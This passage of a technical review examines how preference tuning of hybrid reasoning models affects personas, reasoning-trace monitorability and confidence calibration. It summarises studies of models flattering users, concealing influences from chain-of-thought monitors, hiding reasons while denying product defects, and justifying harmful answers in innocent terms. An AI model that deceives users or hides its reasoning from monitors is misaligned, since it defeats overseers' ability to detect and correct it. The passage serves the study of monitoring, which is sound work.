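Tone and character are closer to what the engineer wants to change. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) used DPO to give models one of 11 personas, such as humorous, loving or sarcastic, each described in about ten first-person statements. The preferred answers came from GLM 4.5 Air, a reasoning model that was given the statements and told to embody them. To make it think about the persona, the researchers began its reasoning trace with a statement that it wanted its response to match its character traits. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, without any such instructions.

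The researchers left both the traces and the instructions out of the training pairs, so the student is trained on in-character answers without the reasoning that led to them. For a hybrid student, this would be direct-answer preference data, even though a model in thinking mode produced half of it.

The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, none of which has a separate thinking mode, so the experiment can't show whether a persona persists after a reasoning trace. But one of its tests is a useful analogy. The original model answered a question in its usual style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a classifier tried to identify the persona in the tuned model's reply. In thinking mode, the answer similarly follows a long reasoning trace that may be in the model's old style.

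After DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. The models mostly kept their personas, but the old style made some replies more like the ordinary assistant's. Maiya and colleagues then used SFT to train the models on 12,000 texts in which each model reflected on its character or talked to a copy of itself. The scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

Using this method on Qwen3 would put its reasoning traces at risk in two ways. The DPO loss includes a likelihood term on the preferred answers, which could train the model to write an empty think block. The second stage, which did most to make the personas robust, is ordinary SFT on text without traces. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, but they measured it on five multiple-choice tests without any reasoning, which would not reveal damage to a thinking mode.

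A model might show a friendly persona only in its answers, while its traces remain the same dry notes on the problem as before. That would satisfy most users. The split would matter more for a trait that affects decisions, such as candour about bad news, because the model could decide on an evasive answer in its trace and then phrase it warmly.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

Comparing released models with thinking on and off shows how much thinking changes behaviour in general. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 11 models in emotional support conversations, using about 25 matched scenarios each. One of their measures, which a language model scored from 1 to 10, was whether a model refrains from giving advice when the user wants to be heard.

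Thinking significantly raised the scores of three models, by 0.33 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.51 for Qwen3.5-27B, and did not significantly lower any model's score. The two modes behaved alike on average, with a mean change of +0.17 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57).

The researchers had earlier concluded that reasoning makes models worse listeners, because three reasoning models scored about two points lower than chat models from the same developers. They withdrew that conclusion after comparing modes within the same model, since the earlier pairs also differed in their weights. The engineer could make the same mistake by comparing her tuned model's thinking mode with another model's direct mode.

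Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models can trust impossible statistics even with thinking on. They showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and varied how one source supported its estimate. Some versions included impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Adding these to a sensible description of the method swayed the models about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones. Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models trusted the two kinds of statistics about equally whether thinking was on or off.

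In some traces, the final answer clearly contradicts the reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 weighed an analyst's estimate of 49 per cent against a consensus of about 82 per cent. It called the analyst's interval suspicious and unrealistically precise, but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52 to 55 per cent. In the scenario with the most obvious error, Sonnet questioned the statistics in 29 per cent of its traces and still endorsed the source in 48 per cent of those. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned them in 15 per cent and endorsed the source in 65 per cent of those, although it always caught the error when asked to review only the claim.

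Pradhan and Goley suggest that preference training may teach models to reward the appearance of rigour, but their experiments don't test whether this habit came from training on direct answers. The developers of these models presumably trained both modes, so similar behaviour in a released model's two modes is weak evidence that training one would change the other.

The form of a model's answers can differ sharply between modes. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on questions about images, checking the visible answers for four faults: leaked reasoning, repetition, contradiction and analysis without substance. All 25 gave more faulty answers in direct mode than in thinking mode. The rates were 29.3 per cent in direct mode and 5.3 per cent in thinking mode for Qwen3.5-27B, and 5.0 and 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The benchmark overstates the typical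 gap because its makers built it around prompts on which direct answers had gone wrong.

A preference for tidy answers would therefore correct many more faults in direct mode than in thinking mode. If the engineer's training removed these faults, the model's direct answers might improve a great deal and its thinking-mode answers hardly at all, even if the preference had transferred fully to thinking mode.

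*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on data with reasoning traces and testing it with thinking off. When the prompt repeated an instruction from training word for word, 17.0 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1 per cent before fine-tuning. Training without traces had given 15 to 16 per cent, so the traces made little difference in direct mode. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, training with traces reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. As with Zhang and colleagues' refusals, the effect of the same kind of data varied widely between models.

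## Effects on monitoring the reasoning trace

A model tuned to please people may start agreeing with users who are wrong, including in thinking mode. Engineers could look for this with a monitor, usually a second language model that reads each reasoning trace and flags signs of trouble, such as a remark that the user would like to hear "yes". The monitor can only flag such signs if they appear in the trace, and tuning on direct answers could remove them in several ways.

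### Monitorability and faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, because the trace only has to let a reader predict or detect the behaviour of interest.

Suppose a user asks which of two job offers to take and mentions that she is excited about the first. The model settles on the first offer as soon as it reads this. It then writes a trace that mentions her excitement, compares salaries and commuting times at length, and concludes that the first offer is better. The trace is not faithful, because the comparison had no influence on the answer. But a monitor looking for flattery could still flag the answer because the trace mentions her excitement.

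In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two properties that a human monitor needs in a trace. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They use these measures because, they point out, nobody can measure faithfulness directly while we cannot yet interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. A language model scores each property from 0 to 4. They include only correct answers to hard questions, since a model may solve an easy question without its trace and write a justification that played no part in reaching the answer.

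The five reasoning models tested averaged at least 95 per cent of the maximum for both legibility and coverage. Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen3 hybrid, came last with 97.3 and 95.3 per cent respectively. These scores show that the traces were readable and nearly complete on exam questions, but a model could score well and still leave out signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tests for such signs. Its system card for the Astra model, quoted in the blog post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models.

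A more direct test adds a cue to the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the cue changed the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, score this with a measure called g-mean². It has to allow for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. At least $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the matching answers are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the matching answers, its score is

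$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{f\,p_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)\times\sqrt{n_0\,n_1},$$

where $n_0$ is the share of answers without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves alone, and $n_1$ is the same share for answers that did not follow the cue although it was present.

For example, suppose a cue raises the share of matching answers from 20 to 50 per cent, so at least 60 per cent of the matching answers are due to the cue. If the monitor flags 48 per cent of the matching answers, the left-hand factor is 0.8. With $n_0 = 0.95$ and $n_1 = 0.90$, the score is about 0.74. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

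### When there is no trace to read

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of bad answers when it has a valid trace, and tuning cuts the share of responses with a valid trace from 100 to 60 per cent. If the monitor catches nothing without a trace, its overall rate falls to $0.6 \times 90 = 54$ per cent. If it can catch 30 per cent of bad answers from the answer alone, its overall rate is $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 30 = 66$ per cent.

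Both figures hold only if bad answers are as likely as others to have a valid trace. They may be less likely to have one, because fine-tuning often destroys the most traces on prompts like those in the training data, and habits learned from that data are also most likely to appear on those prompts. If only 20 per cent of the bad answers had a valid trace, the monitor would catch $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 30 = 42$ per cent of them. An engineer who tested the monitor only on valid traces would still measure 90 per cent. Averaging coverage over valid traces only would also overstate it, because an empty trace has a coverage of 0.

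The reasoning may also move into the answer, as it sometimes did in Cheng and colleagues' Cantonese model. A monitor that reads only the trace would miss that reasoning, but one that reads the whole output might still have access to nearly all of it.

However, reasoning in the answer is more exposed to later training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, note that leading developers avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of traces, and that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal information from it. Preference tuning puts this kind of pressure on answers. If annotators dislike an answer that openly mentions what the user wants to hear, training on their choices may teach the model to stop mentioning it while still flattering the user.

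### Preferences that the trace never mentions

A complete, readable trace may still leave out whatever changed the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how DPO can make this more common. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. To check whether it used them anyway, they replaced the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem and compared the results. Before DPO, having the right solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using the book rose by only 1.6 points.

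Ferreira and colleagues then sampled ten responses to each problem, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top and bottom responses as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to explanations that acknowledged using the book, but it could not detect unacknowledged use. Even without training, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent and lowered the share of acknowledgements from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

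DPO had a similar effect. The researchers made eight comparisons between the original model and the one Ferreira and colleagues had trained with DPO. Half were on a second task, in which the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about jobs. In seven of the eight, the DPO model relied on the forbidden information more than the original did, while its acknowledgements rose by less or fell.

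These pairs included explanations, so DPO could directly reward leaving something out. The engineer's pairs contain no traces, so her training neither rewards concealment in them nor teaches the model to mention its new preferences. If her annotators favoured answers that agree with the user, the tuned model might weigh the evidence evenly in its trace and then agree with the user anyway. It might also argue sincerely for the wrong conclusion in its trace. *Thought Crime* fine-tuned models on harmful behaviour with reasoning disabled. When reasoning was turned back on, some traces justified harmful answers in innocent-sounding terms, and monitors often missed them.

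### How pressure on answers spreads to traces

Feedback spillover is the effect of training pressure on answers spreading to the reasoning trace. It is easiest to see in reinforcement learning with thinking on. Suppose the reward $R$ depends only on the answer $y$, and the model writes a trace $z$ first. Training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

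Training updates include the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ even though the reward is computed without the trace, because the trace helped to produce the answer. Suppose a reward model penalises obvious flattery, and traces containing an explicit plan to flatter usually lead to obvious flattery. Training then makes such traces rarer. The model may have stopped flattering users, or it may have learned to flatter them more subtly without writing down a plan.

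Because the same weights produce both answers and traces, a model that learns to avoid certain phrases in its answers may also start to avoid them in its traces. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that supervising only a model's outputs can teach it to obscure its reasoning, and that this can carry over to tasks it wasn't trained on.

These results come from models that reasoned before producing their outputs. Direct-answer tuning has no trace $z$, so the update contains no gradient term for the trace, and training never reinforces one trace over another. It can affect traces only through shared weights. Experiments that train models on outputs produced after reasoning therefore probably overstate the risk in the engineer's case.

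The closest evidence on training without reasoning is older. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions and answers, without reasoning steps, from MedQA (medical exam questions) and CosmosQA (a test of common sense). They then prompted the tuned models to reason step by step, cut the reasoning off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and asked for the answer.

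After tuning, cutting the reasoning short generally changed the answer less often. Replacing the later steps with filler had a similar result, so the steps seem to have influenced the answer less. The reasoning could also get worse. In one example, the tuned model wrote in step after step that the patient's symptom was "a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately". Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same tests.

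Lobo and colleagues used SFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, so the effect may be smaller for a hybrid model after DPO. A model that has learned to answer medical questions directly may also need its reasoning steps less, which would not be a fault in itself. But a monitor would still be reading a trace that has less to do with the answer.

### What shorter traces still reveal

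If tuning shortens the traces, the lost text might be padding, or it might include the remarks a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a 4-billion-parameter thinking-only Qwen3 and Olmo-3-7B-Think to reason more briefly. They used reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition maths problems, with three kinds of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each output at a fixed length and rewards it if it has reached the correct answer by then.
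- A group length penalty (GLP) gives correct answers a higher reward if they are shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers had other language models predict how the trained model would answer a new question, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The predictors saw its answer about a similar patient, either with or without the trace. If the trace raises their accuracy from $a_{\text{no}}$ to $a_{\text{trace}}$, the gain is

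$$\frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

For the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3 to 77.8 per cent, which is 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The table shows this gain and the model's consistency after each kind of training. Consistency is how often the model gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Gain from the trace | Consistency |
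|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 91.3% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 90.9% |
| L1, target 512 tokens | 30.6% | 89.4% |
| L1, target 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 89.3% |
| L1, target 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 87.8% |

ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42 per cent and GLP shortened them by 65 per cent, without making them less faithful by this measure. The other two models did worse. Across all three models, the gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases.

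Most of the loss came from less consistent answers rather than missing information. The original Olmo model, for instance, predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training, it still described glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but it predicted diabetes about half the time for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. An observer cannot reliably predict such inconsistent answers, however good the trace is.

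Monitorability declined less. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's views, and a monitor had to tell from the trace whether those views had swayed the answer. No trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. In another test, medical questions included a misleading hint, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1's shortest target lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2, including a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 for the smaller Qwen3 model.

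Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked at how the models hid the hint in these very short traces. In 40 per cent of the cases where Qwen3-8B gave the hinted answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in its trace, up from 6 per cent before training. The smaller Qwen3 model more often mentioned the hint but presented it as support for a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds, with the share of such cases rising from 11 to 37 per cent.

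The drop in score depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. With the shortest target, Olmo wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The engineer should therefore compare trace lengths with those of her original model. On this evidence, traces a third shorter would be little cause for concern, while traces 70 per cent shorter would call for a test with misleading hints.

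This evidence may not carry over to direct-answer tuning, because all three methods also rewarded correct answers after reasoning, which encourages a model to keep the useful parts of its trace. Without that reward, direct-answer tuning might shorten traces by the same amount but remove more of the useful parts.

### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

Even an undamaged trace may be a poor guide, because the model may have settled on its answer long before the trace states it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested for this in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of a trace, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment. They then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

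On average, the model's commitment and the trace agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps, meaning that either the model had committed to an answer and the trace contained it, or neither was true. In 58.0 per cent of the detected mismatches, the model kept writing while its estimated commitment barely changed. Much of this text seems unnecessary, since cutting a trace off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one, and replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

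So the engineer's monitor may read pages of deliberation that had no effect on the answer. Preference tuning might add to this if it helps the model settle on answers sooner, though the study did not test it.

But the study measures timing, which a monitor often doesn't need to know. In the job-offer example, the model settles on its answer at the start and then writes a pointless comparison. The trace would fail a timing test but still reveal the flattery. The measure also counts a mismatch whenever the model leans towards the right answer before writing it down, as it might near the end of a good derivation. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models still change their estimates partway through some harder tasks, and they do not conclude that long traces are generally empty or useless.

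Emmons and colleagues also reply that on hard enough tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, so a monitor can read reasoning the model needs. This can be true even when timing is poor, because a model may need the early part of a trace to find the answer and then keep writing after it has found it. In Li and colleagues' results, agreement tended to be lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most, although a single planning benchmark accounts for much of that pattern.

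This reply is weaker for ordinary chat, where Qwen3's largest hybrid model scored as well without thinking as with it. When a model doesn't need its trace to answer, a learned preference can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. The engineer's preference data is mostly chat, so her tuning may have its strongest effect where the trace is least informative.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

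Anwar and colleagues propose training monitorability directly, by rewarding traces that make the model's own output easier to predict. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $y_i$ of $|y_i|$ tokens. The reward for each pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}.$$

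The reward compares the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces. Suppose there are two traces, and a single-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If the probability is 0.5 after both, the trace gives no information about the output and the reward is 0. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

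The full objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \text{LCVaR}_\alpha(r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,z)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

$\text{LCVaR}_\alpha$ is the average reward over the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the traces, usually 75 per cent, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how much the model's outputs after a given trace differ from the original model's, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on this difference. Without the limit, the model could raise its reward by using ordinary phrases as a private code. The method uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

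In one experiment, researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its traces. Its combined score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions then fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the token savings.

The gains were larger for a customer-support version of the same model, which had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. A monitor caught 39.5 per cent of its deceptive answers before the new training and 93.1 per cent afterwards. The share of responses that denied a defect also fell, from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent.

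The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harmful requests and had a monitor predict from partial traces whether the response would be safe. On requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent, even though the traces became shorter. When the researchers rewarded longer traces instead, it fell to 58.6 per cent. The method raised balanced accuracy by about five percentage points on two other sets of harmful requests.

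None of these models had been tuned on direct answers, and the formula suggests that the method would be limited on one that had. If every trace the model writes for a prompt is empty, all the $z_k$ are identical, each output has the same probability after any of them, and every reward is 0, so training has nothing to reinforce. The method could help if the engineer's traces had become vague or incomplete, but on prompts where the model had stopped reasoning altogether, she would first have to restore the traces some other way.

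## Effects on calibration

Users who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how confident the model seems. Tuning can make that confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy without changing any of the answers, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the problem.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$:

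$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence $c_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90 per cent confidence on five and gets four right, and 60 per cent on the other five and gets two right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. The Brier score is

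$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225.$$

Another model also gets six right but gives 60 per cent confidence every time. Its ECE is a perfect 0, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score partly reflects this, at 0.24. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model with two confidence levels scores 0.71, and the one that always gives 60 per cent scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

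### Where the confidence comes from

*CALIBER* (2026) lists three common ways to measure a model's confidence. For example, if the question is which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, one can read the probability the model assigns to the tokens of "Cleisthenes", ask it to state how sure it is, or ask the question ten times and count how often it gives the same name.

Training can affect the agreement among a model's sampled answers differently from its token probabilities. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers from a chat model were essentially the same, whether right or wrong. Agreement among samples can't separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions, but token probabilities still did so slightly better than chance, with an AUROC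 of 0.60.

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO. In a model built on Mistral-7B, the share of questions with only one distinct answer rose from 1.5 per cent after SFT to 4.0 per cent after DPO. The spread of its token probabilities also narrowed by about a quarter. The largest effect in the paper is a rise from 1.0 per cent in the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5 per cent in the released model. DPO can't explain that rise, because Qwen trained its smaller models by distillation. In a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, the share was only 0.5 per cent.

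With thinking on, it also matters when one measures confidence. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths in three ways, none of them DPO, and measured how concentrated its token probabilities were at each stage. After GRPO, the model tended to be more confident before reasoning on problems it went on to fail (AUROC 0.32). Its confidence over the finished traces was useful, since taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of them raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent. After SFT, the same selection lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent.

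### Why preference tuning causes overconfidence

Researchers noticed the problem before reasoning models existed. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) treats it as established that large pretrained models have well-calibrated token probabilities and that models tuned on human feedback are overconfident, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The paper attributes the overconfidence to tuning that doesn't separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its format, so teaching a model to use a format also makes it more confident in its answers.

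DPO adds a cause of its own. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out, its loss fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, rather than the probability of each answer. The difference can be large. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out giving both the same probability. Even with unlimited votes, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(A)-\beta\log\rho(B)\big)=0.6.$$

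With $\beta = 0.1$, training on a 60 per cent preference for A over B multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$. A model that started at even odds would then choose A 98 per cent of the time.

Most datasets record only one vote per pair, which worsens the problem. If that vote is for A, the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and then 0.05 as the number inside $\sigma$ grows from 0 to 1 and then 3, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a proof that this forces a model to be confident about noisy preferences, and a remedy that penalises confident updates on weak preferences.

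The people or models that choose the preferred answers can also reward confidence directly. If they prefer "It was Cleisthenes" to "I think it was Cleisthenes", DPO makes the hedge less likely, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traces overconfidence after reinforcement learning to reward models that favour confident responses, and proposes ways to calibrate them.

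But a model can already be overconfident before DPO. In the same paper's tests of Mistral-7B, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.86 after SFT and 0.87 after DPO on one dataset, and changed by about 0.01 on two others. On the first dataset, the model was almost certain of its answers before DPO, though only 9 per cent were right. An engineer who measured confidence only after DPO could mistakenly blame it for existing overconfidence.

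### Correcting overconfidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a number $T$, chosen using questions with known answers, before converting them into probabilities. With two options and $T = 2$, a 99 per cent probability becomes 91 per cent. This corrects overall overconfidence, but across questions with two options each, it can't change which answers have the highest confidence.

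Further training can improve calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found overconfidence in models tuned with several preference methods, including DPO. Its calibration-aware fine-tuning cut expected calibration error from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent without reducing performance. *CALIBER* trains separate confidence estimates before and after reasoning, and improves calibration with little loss of accuracy. An engineer could in principle use either method after DPO, but the extra training would again change the weights that both modes share.

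### How thinking affects stated confidence

A model that thinks before answering can consider alternatives, notice a mistake and lower its confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

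One of the six pairs was Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Its thinking-mode results in the main tables match those of another model, QwQ, in every column, probably because of a copying error. Six of the 36 comparisons are therefore in doubt. Two additional tests give separate figures for Qwen3-32B, one with confidence stated as a phrase and one as a number. Both used trivia questions from TriviaQA and factual questions from NonambigQA.

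| Confidence and test | ECE, direct | ECE, thinking | AUROC, direct | AUROC, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.079 | 0.673 | 0.778 |
| Phrase, NonambigQA | 0.370 | 0.246 | 0.600 | 0.710 |
| Number, TriviaQA | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| Number, NonambigQA | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

Thinking improved the ranking in all four cases and the expected calibration error in three. Accuracy rose by less than four points, so better answers can't explain most of the improvement.

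To find out which parts of the trace help calibration, Yoon and colleagues edited traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model answer from the edited versions. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.04 with the original traces. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.11, and removing alternatives and backtracking raised it to 0.16, about the same as with no trace. Accuracy stayed at about 73 per cent with both kinds of edit.

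In Rodionov and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text, the part of the reasoning trace that checks the answer shrank most. If tuning shortened a model's traces by removing the same part, the model could become overconfident without becoming less accurate on easy questions.

However, more thinking doesn't always improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger thinking budgets made the models more overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. Thinking can't supply facts a model lacks, so this task may be unusually unfavourable to it. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing a model to continue by adding "Wait" to its trace did not reliably improve calibration. Some thinking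 can therefore be better than none even if extra thinking is useless or harmful.

The benefit may also depend on how a model learned to reason. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer questions about a video when the video doesn't contain the answer. Thinking made one model 4 to 13 percentage points better at declining to answer, but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined less often than the instruct version.

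### Doubt in the trace and calibrated doubt

Traces can express a lot of doubt without being better calibrated. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 outputs from 15 thinking and instruct models. Thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25 to 85 per cent of their outputs, depending on the test, and instruct models in 4 to 28 per cent. But the two kinds of model were about equally likely to show what the paper calls confidence calibration, at 66.1 and 67.9 per cent on MATH-500.

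This does not necessarily contradict Yoon and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. Nyandwi and colleagues' label means that GPT-4o judged a model's expressed certainty to fit the strength of its reasoning. It does not compare stated probabilities with accuracy over many questions. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to call a wrong answer overconfident. That could partly explain why outputs with the label were right 99.6 per cent of the time and those without it only 20.0 per cent.

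Expressions of doubt were more common in wrong answers. But when Nyandwi and colleagues compared several traces for the same question, this link disappeared in thinking models. Doubt therefore seems to indicate that a question is hard, rather than that a particular attempt has failed. It could help users decide which questions to check, but it wouldn't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

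### Direct-mode training tested with thinking on

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained hybrid models in direct mode and then measured their token confidence with thinking on. They were studying selective prediction, in which a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to someone else. Selective prediction depends on how answers rank by confidence as much as on the overall level of confidence.

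They compared two ways of training. GRPO rewarded correct answers. Their own method, PRDO, applied the Brier score to the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. To see why this matters, suppose that an option has a 70 per cent chance of being right, as far as the model can tell, and that the model chooses it with probability $u$. The expected reward for correctness is

$$0.7u + 0.3(1-u) = 0.3 + 0.4u,$$

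which is highest at $u = 1$. The expected Brier score, $0.7(1-u)^2 + 0.3u^2$, is lowest at $u = 0.7$. GRPO therefore rewards certainty, and PRDO rewards a probability that matches the evidence.

The main task was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Gao and colleagues trained each model three times with each method, for 400 steps on 4,000 questions, and tested it on 1,000 others. The models ran in direct mode, but the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, with a limit of 256 tokens. The models therefore learned from short worked answers rather than from final answers alone.

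After GRPO training, with thinking off, 61 to 69 per cent of the Qwen3 models' wrong answers on MMLU-Pro had a confidence of at least 99 per cent. After PRDO training, the share was about 1 per cent or less.

Gao and colleagues then turned thinking on, without further training, and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per output. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro. AURC, which measures the ranking, is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers, averaged over every $k$, so lower is better. ECE was measured before temperature scaling. The accuracies of the trained models and the AURC for GRPO are calculated from reported differences.

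| Model and direct-mode training | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | Outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
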